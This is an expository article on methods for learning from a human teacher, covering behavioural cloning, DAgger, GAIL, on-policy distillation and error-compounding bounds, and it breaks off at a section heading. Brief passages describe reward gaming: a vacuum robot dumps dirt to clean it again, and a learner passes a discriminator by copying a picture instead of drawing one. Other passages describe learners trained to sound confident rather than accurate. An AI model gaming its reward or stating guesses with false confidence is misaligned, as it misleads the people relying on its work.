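# Learning from a Human Teacher by Imitation, by Feedback as Data and by Inferring Preferences

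## Three ways to learn from a teacher's judgements

Methods for learning from a human teacher use a person's examples or judgements, rather than an objective written by a programmer, to determine what a machine learning system learns to do. Developers use these methods to train language models, robots and game-playing programs. A system can copy what the person does. It can learn to predict how the person would judge its work, and then train on those predictions. Or it can treat what the person does and says as evidence of what the person wants.

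### Goals that are easier to recognise than to write down

The obvious alternative is to write the goal down. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, the goal takes the form of a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number, with higher numbers for better ones. The program then searches for the behaviour that collects the most total reward. In a video game, the score can often serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives scrambling an egg as a harder case, because the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings and it is not clear which. A rough version of the reward function can produce strange, unintended behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward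 each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

Experts write faulty reward functions even for toy problems. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many time steps as possible, but could eat only when it was not thirsty. Just over half of the practitioners (53%) wrote a reward function whose optimal behaviour was not what they intended. They tended to use the reward to grade each situation on its own, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, if the reward is the same for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking.

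This task had a short, correct reward function that gave a point for every step without hunger. People replace such rules because programs learn slowly from them, so the study is about turning a known goal into workable numbers. There is no such short rule for a good summary or a tidy kitchen.

Judging a behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to do backflips, but they had no reward function for a backflip, and a person could hardly demonstrate one with a body so unlike a human's. They could still tell which of two attempts was better, and they taught the robot to backflip using 900 comparisons between pairs of short video clips, made in under an hour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed more generally that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the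 right behaviour. As an exception, they noted that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than answering it, unless the answer comes with an explanation.

"Easy to recognise" is a little too strong, because people do not always judge by a standard they already had. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes people grading the output of language models. They needed criteria in order to grade, but they could not say what their criteria were until they had graded some outputs. Grading then changed the criteria, and the paper's term for this is "criteria drift". One grader gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

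### An editor and her machine

An editor, for example, might write summaries of articles and also compare machine-written summaries two at a time, picking the better one. Each summary has an accuracy $a$, the degree to which the sources support its statements, and a confidence of tone $c$, both measured from 0 to 1. A summary with $c = 0$ hedges everything, and one with $c = 1$ hedges nothing.

The editor cares about accuracy, but she often lacks the time to check a summary against its sources, and without checking she can see $c$ far better than $a$. Suppose one summary has $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.4$, and another has $a = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$. She wants the first, but may well pick the second when she is too busy to check.

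The editor is invented but plausible. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators prefer more assertive text and that assertiveness also skews their judgement of errors. Summaries were also an early test of these methods on language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then used more than 64,000 comparisons in which hired labellers judged summaries. The writers and judges were different people, whereas for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) a single pool of labellers did both jobs, which is closer to the editor's position.

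The basic terms can now go on the example:

- The editor is the *teacher*, the human (or group of humans) whose actions or judgements the machine learns from.
- The machine in training is the *learner*.
- The learner's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action or answer in each situation. Here it is $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of answering article $x$ with summary $y$.
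- A *demonstration* is an example of the teacher doing the task, such as a summary the editor wrote herself.
- A *judgement* is the teacher's verdict on the learner's behaviour, in the form of a score, a label or a comparison.

The reward function that matters here is the editor's own, $r(x, y)$, which increases with $a$ and does not depend on $c$. She has never written it down. The example assumes she has one, but real teachers may not. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function might not exist where judgements are subjective and perhaps inconsistent, as in matters of taste.

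### What a teacher can supply

Teachers mostly give demonstrations, scores, comparisons and corrections. A correction changes something the learner has done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it formally as a change $\Delta\xi$ to a stretch of behaviour $\xi$ such that $\xi + \Delta\xi$ is better than $\xi$. A robot's teacher often makes the change by pushing the robot's arm, while the editor makes it by marking the text with a red pencil.

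Metz and colleagues sort feedback along nine dimensions. Three of them are enough to tell these four kinds apart.

| Kind | What the editor does | Purpose | Absolute or relative | Responds to the learner's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a summary | Instructs | Absolute | No |
| Score | Gives a summary 6 out of 10 | Evaluates | Absolute | Yes |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two | Evaluates | Relative | Yes |
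| Correction | Rewrites a sentence | Instructs | Relative | Yes |

The last column matters in practice because scores, comparisons and corrections all concern things the learner produced, including its mistakes. A demonstration may not resemble anything the learner does or can do.

Scores can carry more information than comparisons, because they record how good each piece of work is as well as which piece is better. However, people find it hard to score consistently. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a study with eight participants, people frequently gave different ratings to simulated robot behaviours that had earned about the same reward. (They may have been rating something that the built-in reward leaves out, or the differences may have been noise.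 The data are consistent with both.) A comparison doesn't record how much better one piece is than the other. Picking a summary with $a = 0.9$ over one with $a = 0.6$ leaves the same record as picking it over one with $a = 0.89$.

The list of four is not complete. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has seven classes, including natural language and social behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also include acts that nobody meant as feedback. For example, switching a robot off in a panic reveals something about what the robot was about to do, and lining up the shoes by the front door reveals something about how a person likes the hall.

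### Three targets

*Imitation* trains the learner to do what the teacher would do. If $\pi_T(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the editor would write summary $y$, the learner's policy should be as close to $\pi_T$ as possible. *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, calls the pure case a copycat, an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Imitation would train the machine on the editor's own summaries until it writes what she would have written, including her misreadings.

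*Feedback as data* trains the learner to produce work that the teacher would rate highly. Developers first fit a *reward model* $\hat{r}(x, y)$, a network that predicts how the teacher would score an answer. If the teacher compares answers, they usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability of preferring one answer. They then train the policy to score well on $\hat{r}$. Using a reward model saves labour because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can watch all of it. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the human teachers saw less than 1% of what the learner did. In the editor's case, feedback as data would train the machine to write the summaries that her past comparisons suggest she would pick, and her hurried picks would count as much as her careful ones.

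*Preference inference* tries to learn what the teacher wants. The data never show this directly, so the method needs a *teacher model*, an assumption about how her wants produce what she does and says. For example, it might assume that she picks the more accurate summary when she has checked and the more confident one when she has not. Preference inference would then use both her summaries and her comparisons, allow for the times she did not check, and infer that she wants accuracy. This works only if the teacher model is roughly right.

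*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formulates this third target as a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, but both are rewarded according to it. The robot should help the human get what they want without adopting those wants as its own. For example, a robot that learns that the editor wants lunch should help her get it, not try to get lunch for itself.

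The editor's haste makes the second target differ from the third, and her misreadings make the first differ from the third too. If the teacher never made mistakes, the three targets would be much closer together.

### Christiano's division of 2016

Christiano drew much the same distinctions in 2016 while working on a narrower problem. An agent acts and leaves a transcript of what it did, and somebody has to give the transcript a reward between 0 and 1. A second agent, assumed to be smarter than the first and to make good decisions, is available to help. The problem is how to use this helper so that the first agent's best strategy is to make good decisions too.

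Christiano knew of three basic approaches. In direct supervision, the helper evaluates the agent's behaviour and the agent learns to maximise the evaluations. In imitation learning, the helper does the task and the agent learns to produce transcripts that look like the helper's. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the helper also does the task, but the designer infers a reward function that the helper is approximately maximising and uses it to evaluate the agent. A year later, Christiano and colleagues described the same options for a human teacher. The system can clone the person's demonstrations, a reward function can be extracted from them, or the person can give feedback on the system's current behaviour.

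Imitation learning stays the same when the teacher is a person. Direct supervision becomes feedback as data, because a person has limited time and a reward model trained on her feedback must provide most of the judgements in her place.

IRL is the loosest fit, because preference inference is broader. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Preference inference also allows for teachers who err, and it uses scores, comparisons and corrections as evidence too. Christiano gave a reason for wanting the broader version. If a teacher always builds a perfect tower of blocks quickly, we can't tell from her behaviour whether a clumsier builder, who can't make a tower both tall and stable, should sacrifice height or stability. We would have to ask her. To learn from her answer, the machine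 would need an explicit model of how what she says relates to what she wants.

His division also sorts partly by data, because the helper evaluates in the first approach and performs in the other two. Sorting by target alone gives clearer answers when the data could count as either evaluation or performance.

### One dataset, more than one use

When a person labels a photograph "cat", the label could be treated as a judgement about the photograph or as behaviour for a machine to copy. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, treats it as behaviour to copy. He argues that object recognition systems copy human labellers, just as translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. This makes imitation a dominant way of training machines, even though few researchers describe their work that way. He allows that this isn't necessarily a useful way to think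 about such training.

By the definitions above, he was right about the labels. The task is to label photographs, which the learner did not produce, and the teacher has done that task herself. A classifier trained on her labels therefore learns to label photographs as she would.

But the same kind of label can serve another purpose. Suppose the editor marks a few thousand machine-written summaries "publishable" or "not publishable". A network that learns to assign these marks imitates her as a judge. A second network that learns to write summaries the first will mark "publishable" is learning from feedback as data. Every reward model imitates a judge in this sense, and feedback as data differs from imitation because it adds a second step, in which a policy optimises against the reward model. A third project could use the same marks for preference inference, by adding an estimate of how often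 the editor had time to check and working out how much weight she gives to accuracy.

Developers can use demonstrations in different ways too. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) notes that they can train the policy on demonstrations directly, or give the demonstrated behaviour the highest possible reward and train the reward model on that. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as the teacher's choice from everything she could have shown. Nobody observes those options, and a wrong guess about them can lead to a wrong conclusion about what she values.

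In most of the work that Jeon and colleagues surveyed, a corrective push changed a robot's path but taught it nothing about the person's reward function. Later methods treat the push as evidence of what the person wants. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) builds on these methods and also lets the person move objects in the robot's surroundings instead of pushing the robot. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) derives two sets of comparisons from a single intervention. The first ranks the corrected behaviour above the behaviour it replaced. The second uses the timing of the intervention to rank the robot's behaviours in the moments before it. This second set depends on an assumption about why people step in when they do, and the paper compares several such assumptions.

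## Copying the teacher and why small errors grow

Developers usually try imitation first because it needs no reward function and no theory of how the teacher makes mistakes. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning on recordings of the teacher at work. Its main problem appears only once the learner starts acting on its own.

### Behavioural cloning, step by step

Developers first record the teacher doing the task and split the recordings into pairs $(s, a)$, each made up of a situation and the action the teacher took in it. For a driver, $s$ might be the view of the road and $a$ the angle of the steering wheel. They then look for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

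$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $T$, the *horizon*, is the number of steps in each. In the final step, deployment, the learner observes a situation and draws an action from the policy $\hat{\pi}$, and that action helps determine the next situation.

A policy's probability of reproducing all of the teacher's actions in a demonstration is the product of its probabilities at each step. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the formula selects the policy most likely to reproduce all the recorded actions. The logarithm also penalises confident errors heavily. A learner that gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 on that step, while one that gave it 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, developers often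 minimise the squared distance between the learner's action and the teacher's instead.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model is the same procedure. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) spells out the translation: the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole summary $y$ of article $x$ is then

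$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. To fine-tune a model on the editor's summaries, developers cut each summary into as many pairs as it has tokens, and raise the probability of each token she wrote, given the article and her own words up to that point. The same objective also underlies the pretraining of language models, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out. A language model does have a simpler environment than a car, since the next situation is always the old text with one more token on the end.

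### One slip in a hundred steps

The learner trains on situations from the teacher's runs, but after deployment it faces situations from its own. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that this breaks supervised learning's usual assumption that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. If a driver always keeps to the middle of the lane, the recordings don't show what to do with two wheels on the verge. A learner that drifts onto the verge has to guess, and a bad guess can take it further off the road. Similarly, if the editor never gets a company's name wrong in her first sentence, her summaries contain no example of how to continue after that mistake.

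Suppose the learner slips on 1% of steps and the task has 100 steps. If slips do not spread, the learner spends one step off course on average. If it never recovers from a slip, the chance that it is off course at step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and adding this up over the task gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

So the same error rate puts the learner off course for an average of 37 steps instead of one. The chance of at least one slip is 63%, and an early slip spoils almost everything after it. If the error rate is 0.1% and the learner never recovers, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the average number of steps spent off course, from about 4.9 to about 18.8.

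Ross and Bagnell's bound has the same shape. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the teacher, averaged over the situations that the *teacher* encounters. Then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi_T) + T^2 \epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of chances to slip, and the other is the number of steps that a single slip can ruin. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound allows 100 extra units of cost, one for every step of the task, so it is true but uninformative. It becomes informative when $\epsilon$ is well below $1/T$.

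The bound assumes that $\epsilon$ is the error on fresh situations from the teacher's distribution, not on the training set, and that it makes sense to ask whether two actions are the same. It assumes nothing about recovery, so it has to cover the worst case. Some tasks come close to that case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The paper's formula for this example gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps at a 1% error rate, which is fewer than 37 because a second mistake can cancel the first. In many other tasks, mistakes do less harm. A driver who drifts a little can steer back, and one clumsy phrase seldom ruins a summary.

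### DAgger: asking the teacher about the learner's situations

Recording more of the same demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues used a human expert's steering to train a learner to drive in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. Cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all very similar and contained almost no recoveries.

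Their remedy is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works as a loop:

1. Train a policy by cloning the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what she would do in each of those situations, and add her answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the teacher can take over for some of the steps, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the dataset with situations that later policies never reach. After the last round, developers keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

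In the kart game, DAgger needed only one lap of driving per round to learn a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds. A rival method from Ross and Bagnell's earlier paper, which mixes many policies at random, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The researchers also tried Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the teacher. The program always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned learner often got stuck right up against one, a position missing from its data. DAgger's learner reached those positions during training, was given the correct actions for them, and eventually learned to get unstuck. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the learner read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help with the next one. DAgger got 85.5% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for cloning. Only a small part of the input depended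 on the learner's earlier output, so its errors had less effect on later guesses.

DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of $T$ with a number $u$. This is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi_T) + u T \epsilon + O(1)$$

The last term does not grow with $T$. The error $\epsilon$ now refers to situations that the learner's own policies reach during training. If the teacher can always limit the damage to five steps, then $u = 5$, and the example above has about five steps of extra cost instead of a possible 100. DAgger can teach the learner how to recover only where recovery is possible, so if mistakes can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic growth returns.

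It also demands a lot of the teacher, who must keep answering questions about situations she would not have got into herself. Our editor would have to read hundreds of half-finished machine summaries and decide which word she would write next in each, which few editors would agree to do.

### GAIL: learning to pass for the teacher

Another approach keeps the learner's practice but drops the teacher's answers. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a second network called the *discriminator* takes a situation and an action and estimates the probability $D(s, a)$ that the pair came from the teacher. The two networks train against each other:

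$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_T}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

The learner acts in the environment, and the discriminator trains to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the teacher's recordings. The learner then trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for behaviour that the discriminator rates as more like the teacher's. The full method also rewards some randomness in the policy. If the learner's behaviour matches the teacher's perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 everywhere.

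This helps with compounding error because the learner collects reward over whole runs. The teacher rarely drove the kart near the edge of the track, so a learner that drifts there earns more by getting back to the middle, even though nobody demonstrated how. The learner needs a great deal of practice, which is easy to get in a simulator but may not be on a road.

The discriminator can also learn the wrong difference between the human and the learner. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano discusses an earlier scheme of this kind and imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star that the learner cannot learn to collect. The discriminator may learn to label whoever collects a star as human. The learner then focuses on trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano suggests that the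 human should look at what the discriminator has learned and stop collecting stars. He also warns against training the discriminator only on the learner's latest strategy, because the two can then keep adapting to each other in an endless loop. The discriminator should instead train on all the learner's strategies so far.

### On-policy distillation

For language models, using another language model as the teacher gets around the editor's objection to DAgger. A large model can compute, in one pass, the probability of every token in a text it didn't write. *On-policy distillation* uses these probabilities to correct a smaller model on its own writing. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the learner's current policy, and "distillation" means training one model to match another's output probabilities. Human judgement enters only indirectly, through whatever shaped the teacher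 model.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post that acknowledges DAgger as an inspiration, describes the basic version. The learner writes an answer. The teacher model computes the probability of each token in it, given the learner's text up to that point. Each token then receives the reward

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This reward is positive if the teacher model assigns the token a higher probability than the learner does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. The learner trains on these rewards by reinforcement learning and then writes new answers. According to *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the learner determines where supervision is applied, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities there.

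On average, the reward is minus the *reverse* KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$. Cloning minimises the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi)$. The direction matters when the learner is too small to copy everything. Suppose half the teacher's summaries are prose and half are bullet points. Cloning penalises the learner for missing either style, so the learner may produce a bad mixture of the two. Reverse KL penalises the learner for writing things the teacher would not write, so the learner can settle on one style and write it well.

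Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the token rewards with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is that none are left because they melt. The learner treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher model's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was entirely predictable from the text before it. This helps locate the mistake, but it also means the method does not directly measure whether an answer is correct.

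The post quotes figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. They reached 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. In its own experiment, the lab used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score on the same problems from 60% to 70%. It estimated that further fine-tuning on a teacher's answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, but this is an extrapolation because the lab did not train the fine-tuned model that far.

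By 2026 the method had several variants. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a multi-teacher version that sends each question to a specialist model in the relevant subject. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes self-distillation, where a single model serves as both teacher and learner but is given a different context for each role. For instance, the teacher copy might be given the solution to the problem. Other variants save computation by comparing probabilities only on the learner's most likely tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* uses the top 16.

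*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits on-policy distillation with reducing the compounding errors of imitation on fixed data, and the logic is the same as DAgger's. But a better teacher does not always produce a better learner. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and distilled its own earlier version into it. As expected, the learner lost its gains. They then used a related 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher than the learner, and the learner fell about as far. The method copies a teacher's token probabilities, and the two teachers' probabilities were apparently almost the same on the learner's own text.

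Li and colleagues found two conditions for success. The teacher must have abilities that the learner's training did not already cover, and the two models must reason in similar enough ways to favour many of the same tokens. In successful runs, the overlap between their most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91%. If the overlap starts too low, fine-tuning the learner on the teacher's answers first can rescue the run, which makes plain cloning a useful first stage. They also found that the token rewards get less reliable deeper into long answers, and that instability starts at the late tokens and spreads backwards. This may be because the longer the learner writes, the less its text may resemble anything the teacher would have produced. Unlike DAgger's human expert, who could still judge a kart at the edge of the track, a teacher model may be a poor judge of a long, muddled proof.

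### When length stops mattering

Researchers long read the quadratic bound as a fact about cloning itself. Foster and colleagues show that much of it comes from the older analysis, which counts mistakes step by step. Let $J$ now stand for total reward, which lies between 0 and $R$ for a whole run. Suppose the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the teacher's. With $n$ demonstrations, cloning by the log-likelihood formula satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

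$$J(\pi_T) - J(\hat{\pi}) \leq 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $T$ does not appear. If the task is pass or fail, so that $R = 1$, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a shorter one. If every step can earn up to one point, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the task's length, not its square.

The proof is about whole runs. Until the learner first disagrees with the teacher, it only reaches situations the teacher would also have reached. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same on the learner's runs as on the teacher's, where the data come from. A run with no disagreement earns what the teacher earns, and a run with any disagreement loses at most $R$. Fitting complete recordings by maximum likelihood keeps the chance of any disagreement below a bound that depends on $n$ but not on $T$.

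This is compatible with the 37 lost steps, because that example held the error rate at 1%. Longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from. If training reduces the chance of any error in a run to 10%, and errors are equally likely at every step, the error rate per step is about 0.1% in a task of 100 steps and 0.01% in a task of 1,000.

The result holds only if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, which brings back the extra factor. Teachers who vary their actions at random are also harder to copy, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the horizon.

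The most demanding condition is that $\Pi$ contains the teacher's policy. Foster and colleagues met it in their experiments by using a neural network as the teacher and giving the learner the same architecture. The learner's shortfall did not grow noticeably with length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings needed a more complex teacher. When the teacher is human, there is no guarantee that any network can represent her policy. Foster and colleagues also expect interaction with the teacher to help in practice, though for reasons other than length. For example, the teacher's first move may be very hard to copy while the correction after a bad first move is easy. A learner that can ask for the correction does not need to copy the first move well.

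### Continuous actions

The problem returns in a worse form with robots. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study systems where situations and actions are vectors of real numbers and the learner does not know how actions change the situation. They assume that the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, both when nobody is steering and when the teacher is. Even with this stability, they prove that in some such systems any simple learner's error when it acts exceeds the error achievable on the teacher's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. A learner is "simple" if its action varies smoothly with the current situation, with at most some random noise that does not depend on the situation.

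The learner's own actions make small errors grow. Suppose the learner could be in either of two systems, each with its own teacher, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell which. Each teacher keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not be imitation. Any simple policy that copies the teacher closely will destabilise one of the two. If a deviation then grows by 10% per step, a tenth of a millimetre becomes more than a metre after 100 steps.

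In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. Doing nothing and acting at random both performed worse than every learned policy at first, but better by the end. The lower bound applies to every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning, as long as the resulting policy is simple. GAIL falls outside this argument only because it also trains by acting in the environment.

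These results are consistent with those of Foster and colleagues. A language model that picks the same token as its teacher is in exactly the same situation as its teacher, so it makes sense to count how often the two differ. A robot's joint force almost never equals the teacher's to the last decimal, so by that count the robot is wrong at almost every step, and guarantees based on the chance of disagreement become useless. The robot's success depends instead on the size of each deviation and whether the system shrinks or magnifies it. Errors grow exponentially in only some continuous tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such tasks exist, but controlling the walking figure that Foster and colleagues tested, which also has continuous actions, was evidently not one of them.

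### Chunks, noise and practice

Simchowitz and colleagues found several ways to avoid this problem. One is *action chunking*, where the policy predicts a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out without checking the situation in between. In their simulation, chunks of four actions reduced the error and chunks of eight reduced it further. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates an action by refining random noise in steps, so its randomness can vary with the situation. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path.

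A robot can do better by looking less often and carrying out a chunk of several actions between looks. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, attribute this to stability. Each time the robot looks, a flawed policy may react wrongly to its last deviation. During a chunk it cannot react, so a stable system has time to damp the deviation. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them.

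Chunking does not give this protection if the system is unstable when left alone. In that case, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the teacher's actions during some of them. The noise pushes the robot slightly off its path, so the recordings include the teacher's corrections. Unlike DAgger, this method does not require the teacher to return after each round of training.

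In simulated tests on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, cloning with enough added noise did about as well as methods that let the learner act and then consult the teacher again. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse, partly because a poor early policy led them to collect poor data. So practice is not automatically better than imitation alone, at least if the demonstrations are well chosen. The comparison is limited, however, because the learner in DAgger practises to collect more of the teacher's answers, not to earn reward, and because a simulated humanoid can fall as many times as needed.

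## Imitation when the teacher knows or can do more than the learner

Noisy demonstrations and action chunking help keep a learner close to what its teacher would do. But a learner that imitates closely can still perform badly, because it may lack the teacher's skill or information, or may have learned the right actions for the wrong reasons.

### The block tower

Christiano gave an example of a skill gap in 2016. A teacher stacks blocks quickly, and her tower stays up 99% of the time. The learner is clumsier, and its tower always falls if it works quickly but might stand if it works slowly, so it would do best to slow down. If it imitates her, it will more likely work fast and fail, because she occasionally knocks a tower over but never builds one slowly.

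The reverse KL divergence from on-policy distillation illustrates the problem. If the learner always produces the same outcome, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability of producing that outcome. The divergence is $\log(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$ for a fast tower that falls and infinite for a slow tower that stands, because the teacher never builds one. Minimizing the divergence therefore favors the tower that falls. GAIL has the same problem, since its discriminator can identify any slow tower as the learner's with certainty.

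The teacher could fix this by building slowly too, but she would need to know what the learner can do, and finding a method within its abilities may be harder than doing the task. Christiano's "meeting halfway" proposal uses a discriminator to help her find such a method.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes this as a game between Hugh (the human), Arthur (the learner) and Eva (the discriminator). Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who made each attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, as in GAIL. Unlike in GAIL, Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task. In the tower example, Eva soon learns that fast, standing towers are Hugh's. Hugh can't let his tower fall, but he can slow down. Once some of Hugh's towers are slow, Arthur can pass for him by building slowly as well.

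This works only if Hugh and Arthur can both learn some common method of doing the task. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur will not learn to move at all. More precisely, the game fails if Eva can divide the methods of doing the task into two sets, such that Arthur can't learn any method in one set and Hugh can't learn any in the other.

Eva must also be able to tell success from failure. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and Arthur instead makes small changes to an existing one. Arthur needs only one picture to copy from, but Eva would have to compare the result with every picture in existence to be sure of detecting the copying. Arthur may therefore pass for Hugh without having done the task.

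Christiano likes the scheme because it trains Arthur only to pass for Hugh, not to bring about any effect in the world, so Arthur has little reason to find a harmful shortcut that Hugh would never take. But Hugh has to understand what Eva has learned to adjust to it, and Eva is probably a neural network. He might need detailed feedback, explanations or help from other AI systems. For example, Arbital suggests that a person playing a video game could give an AI-controlled character instructions such as "move to point X", which would make the play look less human. Christiano admitted in the essay with the block tower that it was not at all clear the scheme could work. He also thought researchers do something like it informally, by choosing tasks and demonstrations that their systems can handle.

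### The interview the learner never read

A gap in knowledge is harder to notice. Suppose our editor summarises an article about a merger and writes that the deal will close in March, which she read in an interview with the chief executive. The article gives no month, and the learner trains only on the article and her summary.

Let $h$ be what the editor knows and the learner does not. The best possible copy of her, given only the article $x$, is

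$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, \pi_T(y \mid x, h)$$

Drawing a summary from this policy is equivalent to guessing what the interview said and then writing as if the guess were true. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes this argument about missing information in general. If the article leaves all twelve months equally likely, a perfect copy names the right month one time in twelve. The rest of the time it names a wrong month just as confidently, because the editor never wrote that the month was unknown. The learner has copied her confidence $c$ without the knowledge that made her accurate.

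Developers could put the interview in the learner's input, but they would have to include everything else the editor drew on too, and the learner would give no sign if they forgot something. According to the post, the same problem can arise when teacher and learner have the same information but differ in how well they can use it. A teacher who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a learner that imitates her will rarely use one either, even if it is bad at mental arithmetic. A learner that knows more than its teacher has a milder problem. It may copy her questions, get answers it didn't need, and then act as if it knew no more than she did.

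### Does fine-tuning teach a model to make things up?

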